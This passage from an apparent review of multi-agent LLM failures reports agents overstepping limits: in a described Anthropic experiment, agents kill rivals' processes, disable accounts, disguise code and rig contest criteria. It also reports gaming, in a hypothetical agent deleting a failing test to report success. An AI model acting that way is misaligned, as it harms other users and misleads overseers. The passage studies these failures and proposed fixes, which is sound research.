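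Taken together, the paper's examples show how a team of agents fixing a login bug could lose a rule one step at a time. The user tells the team not to delete files outside the authentication module ("do not delete outside auth" in the paper). One agent's context fills up, and the summary changes the rule to "clean up irrelevant files". The new wording permits deletion and only vaguely limits which files the agent may delete.

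The orchestrator then delegates the cleanup using the summary's wording. The cleanup agent has never seen the original rule, so it cannot check the summary against it. It finds a failing test in another folder, judges it irrelevant and runs a command to delete it. The command is valid, and the operating system carries it out. All remaining tests pass, and the final message reports success. The log records the deletion but not whether anyone had allowed it.

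In this version, no agent knowingly broke a rule. The recorded goal changed in the summary, and every later step followed the changed record. But Li and colleagues also apply the term "constraint drift" to an agent that deletes a failing test to make the task look successful. If that agent still had the rule, it broke a rule that was intact in its record, which is much closer to goal shift. Constraint drift therefore covers both lost records and changed goals. The last column of the table is an interpretation based on the definitions used here.

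| Type of constraint drift | Example | Measured in the paper? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A summary changes or omits the rule | No | Lost goal record |
| Authority | Permission to read becomes permission to edit | No | Lost goal record |
| Information flow | A secret key enters an internal message | Yes | Undecidable |
| Accountability | A log does not show who authorized a deletion | Only through the logs of a replay | Lost information about past decisions |
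| Utility-induced | An agent deletes a failing test to report success | No | Goal shift, if the agent had the rule |

The file-deletion example is therefore hypothetical. Li and colleagues instead measured leakage of private data in 4,979 existing traces from the AgentLeak benchmark. Sensitive information appeared in the final output of 27.2% of traces, in messages between agents in 68.8%, and in shared memory in 46.7%. Filtering the final output cut leakage there to 2.9% but left the other two figures unchanged. With all three channels filtered, 5.7% of traces still had a leak somewhere.

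These numbers are good evidence that checking only the final answer misses most leaks. They are weaker evidence of drift, because a leak in an internal message does not show that the agent lost a rule against leaking. The agent may have applied the rule only to what the user sees. The researchers also filtered recorded text instead of running the agents again, so the results do not show how the agents would respond to losing part of a message.

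Other work supplies some of the missing evidence. The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues covers the first step, in which a summary drops a rule. A²-Failures describes scope distortion in delegation but does not report how often it occurs.

### Keeping the instruction outside the conversation

Li and colleagues propose to stop relying on agents to pass rules along. Software would store each rule as a signed record with its scope, version, expiry date and a test that a program can run. Before a risky action such as deleting a file, the software would check the action against the current rules and the permissions of the agent requesting it. In simplified form, it carries out an action *a* only if

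current(*a*) ∧ permitted(*a*) ∧ *p*1(*a*) ∧ … ∧ *p*n(*a*)

where *current* means that the agent is working from the latest set of rules, *permitted* means that its delegated authority covers the action, and each *p* is the test for one rule. In the login example, the patching agent could write only to the authentication folder and the cleanup agent could remove only temporary files. The command to delete the test would fail even if the cleanup agent's note told it to clean up everything.

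This protects the rule only after someone has translated it into a test, and that translation is another handoff. "Do not delete outside auth" is easy to turn into a list of folders, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that "be careful with this data" is harder to turn into a test. A check can also be too strict. In another replay, the strictest filter removed every forbidden disclosure, but also all the information the final output was allowed to contain. The best filter kept all the permitted information and let 1.7% of forbidden disclosures through.

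A simpler approach is to give every agent the same written rules. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) studied software and consulting tasks and found that teams paid less attention to safety than single agents running on the same model. Asking the agents to criticize one another's work or to coordinate in a group chat did not reliably help. Having a coordinator publish a safety specification reliably helped, as did appointing one agent as safety lead.

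Jones attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents on a team check less for problems in the system as a whole and tend to explain away the ones they encounter. The success of a safety lead supports that explanation, because a lead changes who is responsible for checking. The published specification could have worked either by restoring instructions lost in delegation or by making that responsibility explicit.

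### Agents with conflicting assignments

Instructions can also be impossible to carry out together even when every agent receives its own intact. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to a server running a Python program. It told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language, without mentioning the other copies. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

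The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work and assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, disabled one another's accounts and disguised their own code. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force and then undid its victory. In many of the truces, the agents removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene.

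The conflict began with a missing fact. The agents did not know that their rivals had legitimate instructions of their own, and their belief in deliberate obstruction was false. Supplying that fact makes a truce possible but does not make the assignments compatible. Let *Gi* be the set of outcomes that satisfy agent *i*'s assignment. If the server can run the program in only one language, then

*G*1 ∩ *G*2 ∩ *G*3 = ∅

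and no amount of communication will let all three agents succeed. So a group can fail with every agent's goal intact, at least if the goal is the literal instruction to migrate the program. The fault lies in how the assignments were made.

The sabotage needs a separate explanation. Anthropic observes that an instruction such as "buy me new shoes" carries unstated limits on size and budget. A request to migrate a program presumably carries an unstated limit against attacking other users of the server. An agent that disables a colleague's account follows the wording of its assignment but probably not the user's wishes. This counts as goal shift only if unstated limits are part of the goal. Some agents seem to have recognized such a limit. One copy of Mythos Preview noted that it could revoke the others' access, and called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

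In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled their conflict with a performance contest between the languages. The Rust agent helped choose criteria that looked neutral but were likely to favour Rust, and the losing agents gave up their assignments. By the definitions used here, the losing agents departed from their goals with full information and an intact record, but their departure ended the conflict. Asking the users would still have been better, because nobody had authorized the agents to decide which users to disappoint.

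### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Most people who share a resource have competing requests that still allow a compromise. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied this situation in 77 scenarios across four environments: a shared computing budget, a fully booked clinic, group orders and bookings, and a queue of code changes waiting for a release. They compared a single coordinator agent that serves every user with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Agents could exchange messages in only some of the teams. They are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

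Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments. With the shared computing budget, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best possible result when they couldn't exchange messages and 30% when they could, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Messages closed about 40% of the gap (23 of 57 points). The rest could come from facts that the agents never exchanged, but it could also arise because the coordinator weighs all the users' interests itself, while each team member serves only one user.

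The release queue helps to separate these explanations. Four users each wanted a code change merged before a deadline, and there was time for only some of them. The coordinator merged changes almost exactly in order of value, but in the teams the order agreed with value for only 19% to 49% of pairs of changes. When the researchers told every Opus 5 agent the release manager's priorities, the team did about as well as one with a leader, and teams with both a leader and the priorities outperformed the coordinator. This suggests that much of the problem for Opus 5 was that the agents didn't know whose change mattered most. Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the last change, which amounts to telling one agent to give up its user's request for the sake of the others.

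The clinic provides the most direct test of lost facts. Each urgent patient who calls has a separate agent, which must move a routine appointment to make room and then rebook the displaced patient. In the "assembled" version, each patient gives all the relevant facts in a single call. In the "scattered" version, the same kind of information comes in over two to five calls, sometimes from a relative. If lost facts cause the teams' poor results, the gap between team and coordinator should be larger when the facts are scattered.

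| Model | Scattered: team / coordinator | Gap | Assembled: team / coordinator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.9% / 92.6% | 35.7 | 92.8% / 96.8% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 44.9% / 70.2% | 25.3 | 89.6% / 89.9% | 0.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 44.8% / 59.6% | 14.8 | 85.2% / 88.7% | 3.5 |
| Opus 5 | 70.2% / 84.6% | 14.4 | 71.1% / 83.3% | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 67.9% / 76.3% | 8.4 | 82.5% / 92.1% | 9.6 |

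For the first three models, the gap nearly disappears when each agent has the facts together, so scattered information explains most of it. For Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max, scattering makes little difference to the gap. When Opus 5's agents failed a patient whose facts were scattered, the agent handling the case had every fact about the patient's urgency 57% of the time when it took its last action. These agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment.

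The researchers corrected this by instructing the agents not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both models then did better than the coordinator did without those instructions. For Opus 5, the rule about same-day visits seems to account for most of the improvement, since all three sets of instructions that included it gave similar results. Its agents had the facts but lacked a clear enough rule about which appointment should take priority.

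Messages did not help Opus 5 in the clinic either. Its teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without a message channel and 69.5% with one. All the agents could already share facts through the patient notes and calendar, so the messages may have distracted them more than they informed them.

### Reading messages before ordering

In the group-order environment, agents fill a shared food cart or divide the cost of a rental among 4 to 16 users. One user makes a specific request, such as having only a side dish or paying more than an equal share so that others can pay less. The run succeeds if the final order or booking meets that request. The coordinator succeeded about twice as often as the teams did.

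Paliskara and colleagues then changed the platform so that an agent had to read its fellow agents' messages before it could commit the order. They report that more of the failed group orders succeeded with this change than when they were simply run again. The comparison with a rerun matters because some failed runs will succeed on a second attempt by luck.

With this fix, the platform rejects an order if the agent has unread messages, much as the version check for shared files rejects a write if the agent has missed an update. The fix doesn't give the agent a new goal or tell it to be more considerate. For the orders it corrected beyond what rerunning alone would have, the likely cause of the error was that the agent had not read a colleague's message. The message was in a mailbox but not in the agent's context, so the agent acted on a mistaken belief about what the group wanted.

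The check might also have helped in ways unrelated to reading the messages. It delays the order, which gives slower agents time to write, and it interrupts an agent that is about to finish, which may prompt it to reconsider. A control that imposed the same delay without showing the messages would separate these effects from the effect of reading them. The check can't help if the user's agent never passes the request on, or if the ordering agent reads the request and decides against it.

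The clinic results suggest that this last possibility is real, since Opus 5's agents often had the facts and still did not book the patient. A required reading step would probably not help much in those cases, and a stricter booking rule would not help much when an agent hasn't read the request in its mailbox.

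## How groups of agents leave their task

Agents can end up working on the wrong task even when they read every message in the group. In a discussion, each message becomes part of the context for the next one, so one agent's small change to the question can spread to the whole group.

*Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript in which a group leaves its task in two turns. Three agents had to choose "dresser" or "fan" to complete a sentence saying that Jan dusted the dresser more often than the fan because one of them "was easier to reach". Two agents correctly chose the dresser. The third pointed out that the fan was harder to reach, rewrote the end of the sentence to say so, and chose "fan". The others outvoted it, but in the next turn both adopted the rewritten sentence, and the group's answer changed to "fan".

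All three agents were right about the furniture, but they mistakenly completed a version of the sentence that one of them had altered, even though the original was in every prompt.

If *r* is the task as written and *m*1, *m*2 and so on are the messages, then a model writes message *t* with probability

*π*(*mt* | *r*, *m*1, …, *mt−1*)

As messages accumulate, the task stays the same length, so the group's own text takes up a growing share of the context. Becker and colleagues limited this growth by showing each agent only the task, the current answer and the latest turn of discussion. This keeps the task prominent, but even a good argument drops out of the context after a turn unless an agent repeats it, so the group can lose state as well as focus.

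### Conversation that feeds on itself

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied conversations between models that had no task. They let three copies of a model converse for 1,000 rounds and repeated this three times with each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The vocabulary kept growing, but the range of meaning stayed narrow. The second half of a conversation differed in meaning from its first ten rounds by an average of only 0.19, on a scale where 0 is identical. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, had a wider range of meaning.

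None of 13 kinds of intervention reliably widened the range within a conversation, including mixing different models and injecting outside ideas every 30 rounds. Making word choice more random narrowed it. With Phi-4, the most random setting multiplied the vocabulary by 36, while the measure of range fell from 0.15 to 0.02. A single model continuing its own text showed a similar pattern, so the cause may be feedback from earlier text, whether or not other agents are involved.

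These conversations had no assigned task, so they can't show how agents leave one. They do support the idea that a model's earlier text makes its later text more like it. They fit less well with the idea that agents move steadily further from where they began. A group that adopts a wrong idea early may be more likely to stay near it than to move on to another.

Agents with a job to do also go off topic. In the second phase of Project Vend, an experiment in which AI agents run a shop, Anthropic gave the shopkeeping agent, Claudius, better tools and added an agent called Seymour Cash as its chief executive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, developers found logs in which the two spent their nights discussing "eternal transcendence". The conversation was unrelated to the shop, but it may have done little harm, since a shop often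 has no work at night and this one was making money.

### Falling scores in long debates

Becker and colleagues call the loss of focus in debates "problem drift", which they define as a systematic decay in performance as agents gradually diverge from the initial task. Their measure covers only the performance. If *Mr* is the score of the group's answer after round *r*, from 0 to 1, then

FOCUS*r* = *Mr* − *Mr−1*

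A debate has drifted if these round-to-round changes in score add up to a negative number. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sum is the last score minus the first. A group that answers a multiple-choice question correctly in round 1 and wrongly in round 7, the last round, gets 0 − 1 = −1, whatever happened in between.

The researchers tested ten tasks. For each question, three agents with different expert roles, such as a translator and a native speaker, debated for seven turns and voted after each. The table compares the final answers with the first ones for agents running on Llama 3.1 70B. In the remaining debates, the score did not change overall.

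| Task | Ended worse | Ended better |
|---|---|---|
| Translating sentences | 69.9% | 13.2% |
| Paraphrasing sentences | 69.5% | 26.5% |
| Summarizing news articles | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| Following precise instructions | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| Science questions for experts | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| General knowledge at an advanced level | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Completing ambiguous sentences | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| Everyday moral judgements | 8.2% | 5.7% |
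| Questions that need several steps of reasoning | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| Algebra problems | 4.7% | 3.8% |

More debates got worse than better in every task, though the difference is small for algebra and the science questions. In the paper's headline figures, the score fell at some point in 76–89% of debates for the three writing tasks and 7–21% for the rest. The detailed results put news summaries slightly below the first range, at 74.6%. The paper's summary describes the tasks in the second range as complex, but the 21% comes from the instruction-following test. Debates that drifted recovered their earlier score in 45% of cases for moral judgements and in only 9% for translation.

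The rates for writing are high partly because the researchers scored each text against a reference version, so a harmless rewording can count as drift. In one debate about a translation, the agents changed "such a statement would be arrogant and condescending" to "such an assertion would be presumptuous and condescending". Most readers would accept either version, but the BLEU score reported in the transcript, which measures shared word sequences, fell from 56.59 to 0.

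The design also encouraged unnecessary changes. In 99% of debates, the agents first agreed within two turns, but they had to continue for all seven and were prompted each time to "improve the current solution". If they could have stopped when they agreed, they would have had fewer chances to spoil a good answer.

In a supplementary test with the newer GPT-5-mini, 58.9% of the advanced knowledge debates ended worse, compared with 8.7% for Llama, and no question had a correct answer in all seven rounds. Since GPT-5-mini is the stronger model, results this poor seem more likely to come from a problem with answer formats or scoring than from drift.

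### A changed goal or a worse answer

Eight experts examined 170 of the drifting debates and marked every problem they saw in the turn where the score fell and the turn before it. They found a lack of progress in 35% of cases, poor feedback in 26% and a lack of clarity, such as overanalysis or trivial changes, in 25%. Agents can have any of these problems without adopting a new goal. Becker and colleagues note that a lack of progress can't lower the score by itself, because the score falls only if the answer changes. They attribute the drop to agents making small harmful edits once they have run out of useful things to say.

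The category closest to a changed goal, "task non-compliance", covers going off topic and following instructions badly, and it applied to 35 of the 170 debates (21%). Even this category includes agents that were still working on the original problem. On one biology question, the agents had the right answer, B, until one of them proposed a more elaborate mechanism and labelled it "Option B-variant". The group voted for it, although the question allowed only the four listed options.

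There is also some direct evidence that falling scores and leaving the subject are different things. A second version of the measure, based on how similar in meaning the discussion was to the task description, had almost no correlation with the original (0.024). Such similarity is a crude test of relevance, since agents can discuss a useful side issue or give a wrong answer in the words of the question. But the result does not support treating the drift rates as the rates at which groups leave their task.

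Every prompt repeated the task, so the agents had not lost the record of their goal. The remaining explanations are errors of belief, errors of reasoning and changes of goal, and the transcripts contain plausible examples of each. In one group, which was asked what percentage of Chinese teenagers had been in a fight at school, an agent cited a nonexistent 2015 World Health Organization (WHO) survey. A second agent, in the role of a WHO data analyst, confirmed that the survey was reliable. By the next turn, all three agents had changed their answers from the correct 19% to 29%. This was an error of belief, because the agents were still trying to answer the question.

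Another group had to repeat a question about the film *The Lord of the Rings* word for word and then name the actor who played Gandalf. It did both correctly in the first turn. One agent then added a note on the two versions of the character, which it admitted was "not necessary for solving the task" but might interest fans. A second agent approved the note, though it had called such extra information unnecessary a turn earlier. The longer answer failed the test. This is the best candidate for a goal shift, because the agents knew what the task required and began to serve a different purpose, which was to interest fans. They may also have thought the prompt's request for an improvement permitted the addition.

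MAST's label for task derailment could fit the Gandalf case and perhaps the altered sentence about the fan, but not the invented survey. The FOCUS score counts all three in the same way.

### Steering a debate back

Becker and colleagues tested two repairs on the advanced knowledge questions, using the answer key to detect when a score had fallen. The first, DRIFTPolicy, gives a fourth agent a list of common errors and has it advise the group. The second deletes the bad turn and regenerates it.

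The paper reports that DRIFTPolicy repaired 31% of drifting debates, a figure its conclusion links to weaker agents. The detailed results for Llama 3.1 70B show a smaller effect. Out of 373 debates, the average number that drifted fell from 49.0 to 39.7 with advice (a 19% reduction) and to 35.7 with a simple retry (27%). Because advice reduced drift less than a retry did, these results don't show that it corrected a particular problem.

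DRIFTJudge, a model that detects drift without an answer key by comparing each answer with the previous one, caught 57% of the drifting cases, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. When it was combined with a repair method, DRIFTPolicy, debates using the small model Qwen2-7B scored 39.4% by the seventh turn, compared with 39.2% without the repair. The repaired debates lost only 0.08 points of accuracy over the seven turns, compared with 3.66 for the others, but they had started from a lower accuracy.

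A supervisor may need training to be useful. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, built a steering agent to supervise other agents. After each step, it quickly judges whether an intervention could change the outcome, and reasons at length only if it probably could. To train it, the researchers restarted recorded runs from the same point with and without an intervention and rewarded the interventions that led to better results. In a five-role team, an untrained supervisor lowered performance, while the trained one raised it by 5.34 points.

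Shen and colleagues call the problem goal drift, in which a temporary aim displaces the overall goal. In their multi-agent example, a verifier keeps rejecting answers that already satisfy the user, because it will accept only answers that are beyond doubt. Under the definitions used here, the verifier may still have its original goal. It was told to check answers, and it does so too strictly for the good of the team. Training on results can correct this behaviour without establishing whether the verifier had the wrong aim or misjudged the answers.

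### A wrong framing that the group shares

The altered sentence about the fan is an example of wrong framing, which is common in failed debates. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer. The subjects included medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Most had three, five or seven agents. The agents answered alone in the first round, then saw one another's answers, reasons and stated confidence. The researchers built a taxonomy called AgentInteractError from these records, mainly using language models. Its detailed labels matched those of human annotators fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1.

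They then compared 2,277 of the failures, leaving out programming, with 500 debates that reached the right answer.

| Problem | Failed debates | Successful debates |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 60% | 8% |
| Premature consensus | 71% | 20% |
| Errors of reasoning or understanding | 35% | 35% |

Individual mistakes were equally common in the failures and the successes, which suggests that success depends largely on whether the group corrects them. But part of the contrast follows from the definitions. "Persistent wrong framing" means that agents keep a flawed interpretation after a correction has appeared, and a group that does so to the end will seldom answer correctly. An annotator may also be less likely to notice hasty agreement when the agreed answer is correct. The model that labelled the failures was told that they had failed, while the one that labelled the successes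 was not told the outcome.

Errors peaked in the second round, when agents first read one another's answers. Reasoning errors became rarer at that point and consensus errors more common, and failures to recover made up a growing share of errors in later rounds. Agents' stated confidence also rose during the debates, by 10.5 points in those that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a correct one.

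Discussion in these groups more often preserved an early mistake than created one, as Kong and colleagues' results would suggest. Pitre and colleagues tracked the majority answer in six of the subjects. The majority started wrong and stayed wrong in 40.6% of debates, and started right but ended wrong in only 3.6%. Groups that lost a correct majority therefore made up about 8% of the failures (3.6 / 44.2), though the share was about 32% in ethics.

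A shared wrong framing may be a false belief or a different task, depending on what the agents misunderstood. If they misunderstood the facts, for example by assuming that a film's director also wrote it, they have a wrong *b* but are working on the right task. If they misread the question, as the agents did with Jan's fan, they are in effect doing a different task while believing it is the one they were given. This is a state failure about the goal because their belief about *g\** is wrong, as it is when agents follow a request that the user has since replaced.

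Persistent wrong framing appears to be more common than misinterpreting the question. Pitre and colleagues labeled the two separately, and found wrong framing in 62% of the 3,211 failures and misinterpretation in 351 (11%). Misinterpretation was somewhat more likely after a group had switched back and forth between answers. It followed in 10.4% of such cases, about 1.4 times the rate in comparable debates, so an unsettled discussion may sometimes cause agents to lose track of the question.

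Neither kind of misunderstanding is enough to count as a change of task. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines a change of task as a change in the governing objective. An agent fixing a login bug is refining its task if it also updates a related security library, but it has left the task if it starts speeding up unrelated database queries. By this definition, the agents stayed on task in almost all the debates that Pitre and colleagues describe, because they were still trying to answer what they thought was the right question. The agents did keep their framing after a correction, but this doesn't show that they refused to return to the task, since an agent that thought the correction was mistaken would do the same.

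The effect of retrieval supports this reading. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, giving the agents access to evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. It also reduced wrong framing and premature consensus, while adding agents, assigning roles or appointing a supervisor had no detectable effect on either problem. Evidence supplies missing facts but would do little for agents that had abandoned the question. But it also makes the questions easier, so both problems could have become less common simply because fewer debates failed. Restating the question before the second round, with no new evidence, would show how many of the remaining failures came from misreading it.

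### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

In a debate, agents influence one another turn by turn. When one agent takes over a long job from another, it may receive the whole history at once. Menon and colleagues tested this with the simulated hedge fund that Arike and colleagues had designed. They used GPT-4o-mini, which drifts easily, and newer models from four families: GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the money invested in line with the goal and against it:

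*GD* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*B*for − *B*against) / *B*total

With 80% of the money in suitable stocks and 20% in unsuitable ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

The agents had to maximize profit while receiving emailed complaints about the fund's effect on the environment. Over 30 steps, all the newer models' drift from the profit goal stayed at or very near zero. The researchers then gave each model the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had given in and bought cleaner, less profitable stocks. Each model continued from that transcript for ten steps, with the profit goal still in its instructions.

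Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the emails themselves, but now they generally drifted further after taking over. In one run, Qwen wrote that a clean-energy company was "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability", a commitment that existed only in its predecessor's messages. The versions of Gemini and Claude with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the right goal.

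In a harder test, the agents had instructions to reduce emissions first and switch to pursuing profit once the fund met a target. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and ten steps beyond it before handing over to the model being tested. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

Not all of this is a change of goal, because the score also counts stocks that the fund already owns. The new agent inherits its predecessor's portfolio and can reach zero only by selling it. In the harder test, most models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old ones. Similarly, in a run without a handover, Qwen named the right goal and identified two holdings as "prime candidates for sale", but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". It did this even though its instructions told it to reinvest money from earlier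 purchases. Such an agent has the goal and the facts but seems unsure which earlier decisions it may reverse. The wording of the instructions also mattered for GPT-5-mini, which kept fully to the goal only when told explicitly that existing investments counted.

The size of the effect in other settings is uncertain. All the takeovers in the first test continued a single transcript from GPT-4o-mini, and results varied between runs. In a second simulation, agents prioritised patients in a hospital emergency room. Their instructions were to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure to favour the most seriously ill. After a takeover under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio and leaves less room for ambiguity.

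The stock-trading results mean that replacing a weak agent with a stronger one partway through a job may not return the team to its task. Handing over the complete transcript preserves facts and instructions that a summary might drop, but it also gives the new agent many examples of the wrong behaviour. Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring the context that agents inherit. The new agent would probably also benefit from the original assignment, a current list of holdings and clear permission to reverse earlier decisions.

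The experiments did not include a handover by summary. A summary could leave out most of the misleading examples, but if the drifting agent wrote it, it might describe sustainability as the fund's policy. A successor that received only that summary would start with an incorrect record of its goal.

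## How agents leave their assigned roles

An agent's goal record includes its assigned role. In role drift, the agent stops behaving as that role requires, often because it has taken over another agent's function, though it may still be working on the team's task. For example, a buyer's agent might start speaking for the seller.

Agents leaving their roles accounted for only 1.5% of the failures in the MAST data, but the agents in those teams shared a goal. When agents represent different people, an agent that leaves its role can also switch sides. An agent can also stray from the task while staying in its role, as the overly strict verifier described by Shen and colleagues shows.

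### A buyer that writes the seller's offer

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied conversations between a customer agent and a seller agent. In one, a customer agent running on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wants to buy lithium-ion battery cells. The seller agent replies that it can't find details of the cells in its catalogue and offers general guidance. The customer agent then makes a formal proposal on the seller's behalf, writing "Great news—we can meet your requirements" and offering 100,000 cells at $3.20 each, with delivery in 25 days.

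The researchers call this echoing, meaning that an agent abandons its assigned identity and mirrors its partner. The customer agent's role was in its standing instructions throughout. The researchers also published some of the reasoning of a customer agent, running on o3, that ended up writing a supplier's proposal. The reasoning includes the words "As a customer agent" and a plan to ask for quotes. It may come from another conversation, since it mentions steel tubing and fasteners rather than batteries, but it suggests that an agent can state its role correctly and still leave it.

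Echoing does not always work against the agent's goal. In a car sale, the dealer's agent asked $35,500 for a Toyota and another $500 for a backup camera. The customer's agent replied as if it were the salesperson, offering to "include the backup camera for you" and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer's agent accepted, which saved the customer $1,000.

### How often agents echo

Shekkizhar and colleagues paired 22 customer models, counting different reasoning settings separately, with three seller models. The agents booked hotel rooms, sold cars and negotiated supplies in more than 2,500 conversations. Each agent had its own private instructions, tools and scoring rule, and saw only the other agent's messages.

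GPT-4o checked each completed conversation for echoing, in which one agent takes on the other's identity. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 91.1% of 150 conversations. Other judges applied stricter criteria for staying in role. On a common sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of conversations, while GPT-4.1 found it in 46.2%. Comparisons between agent models are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

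Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70% across models from 2024 and 2025. When GPT-4o played the customer, it echoed in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations in every domain, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. These large differences suggest that echoing is not a fixed property of conversations between agents.

Most models also echoed less in a medical consultation, where one agent played the doctor and the other the patient. Llama 3.1 8B echoed more, at 30% compared with 11.5% in the commercial domains.

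More reasoning made little difference. The average echoing rate was 37.7% without reasoning and between 32.7% and 32.9% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which could mean that role instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. But when the two models that echoed least, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, did echo, they began around turns 3 and 4.

The researchers tried three fixes:

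- They made the role instructions more explicit, eventually telling the customer that it was not responsible for the hotel's business success. This helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 60%.
- They required each reply to have a separate field in which the agent stated its role. Echoing then averaged about 9% in the GPT and Sonnet models. The test left out the Gemini models, which included the worst performer, so comparing this 9% with the average for all models would exaggerate the benefit.
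- Every few turns, they added a reminder of the role to the agent's own previous message. This disrupted the conversation, because agents began to write the reminder themselves. One customer told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed, asked whether it could help with anything else, and then added the line "You are a customer agent."

That last message contains the correct role but clearly departs from it, so having the role in the text does not ensure that the reply follows it.

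### Three explanations

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) studies simulated conversations between a client, who has a problem and a detailed personality, and a responder, who listens and replies. It offers three explanations for echoing.

One explanation for why agents leave their roles is that they confuse which speaker they are. Chat models learn from conversations in which one label marks the user's messages and another marks the assistant's. When two models talk, the software may give both the same transcript with the same labels. At least one agent then sees labels that do not match its role, and may continue the conversation as the wrong speaker. This is an error about state because the agent misattributes messages.

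An agent can also leave its role by reverting to the behavior it was trained for. Developers train these models mainly to be helpful assistants, and rarely to play a customer who pushes back or a client who needs advice, so a model in such a role may gradually return to helping. This is closer to a change of goal, since the agent can still identify its role while pursuing a different one.

The third explanation is that the agents copy each other's deviations. If the client gives advice once, the responder may start to behave like a client, and each slip makes the next more likely. This explains how drift grows, but something else has to cause the first slip.

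One of their transcripts fits all three explanations. A client says that financial planning has become overwhelming, and the responder suggests starting with the basics. The client replies, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Ten messages later, the client tells the responder, "I'm here for you", and the responder thanks it. The client may have mistaken itself for the responder or reverted to giving advice, and the responder confirmed the exchange of roles by thanking it.

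### Rewriting the history from each agent's side

Luo and Laban tested a change to the labels. Their software stores each message with the name of its speaker, then prepares a separate copy of the history for each agent *i*:

label*i*(message) = SELF if *i* wrote it, PARTNER otherwise

The words and their order stay the same. The researchers tried this with all nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, using 50 personalities and three conversations for each.

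Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary shared history, depending on the pairing, and in none with the rewritten history. A judge model still flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations with the rewritten history, so the rewrite eliminated echoing only if the annotators were right about those conversations.

The clients' personalities still drifted. The researchers asked each client questions such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" before and during the conversation, and measured how far the answers moved apart in meaning:

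drift = 1 − cos(first answer, later answer)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two answers. Rewriting the history lowered this drift by only 0.006 to 0.042, and the smallest reduction could be due to chance. Correct labels therefore kept clients from acting as responders but did much less to keep their motives and feelings constant.

The fall in echoing is good evidence for speaker confusion, because the models and their training did not change. It does not rule out the other two explanations, because correct labels may also remove cues that trigger the habit of assisting and prevent the first slip that the agents would otherwise copy. Luo and Laban expect the method to address speaker confusion and copying, and to partly offset the effect of training.

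The earlier echoing study suggests that speaker confusion is not the only cause of echoing. Its agents kept separate histories, and the published code for the role reminder finds an agent's own messages under the label "assistant". Each agent's own messages were therefore apparently labelled correctly, yet many agents still echoed. Customers also echoed more than sellers, as one would expect if training favours the service side of a conversation.

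The first two explanations can also apply together. In that study, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent playing a customer referred to "the user" in its reasoning and planned to report back to keep things flowing, although it was talking only to the hotel's agent. If the model mistook the hotel's agent for a user it should serve, it had a false belief about its partner that came from its training.

### Taking a partner's goal for one's own

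Confusion about who said what can also change the goal an agent reports. Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, linked two copies of a small model so that one could read the other's key-value cache, the internal record of text a model has processed. Both copies had to choose a delivery service. One had instructions to favour speed and the other reliability, and only the first had information about a Thursday surcharge.

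The receiving copy always reported the surcharge correctly, so the information had arrived. But when Xu asked which priority it had been assigned, it named its partner's in 49.3% of answers with Qwen3-4B and 49.1% with Llama 3.1 8B, even though the partner's record included the partner's name. Neither model made this mistake when the partner sent a signed text message instead. With an unsigned message, Qwen made it in 14.6% of answers and Llama in none.

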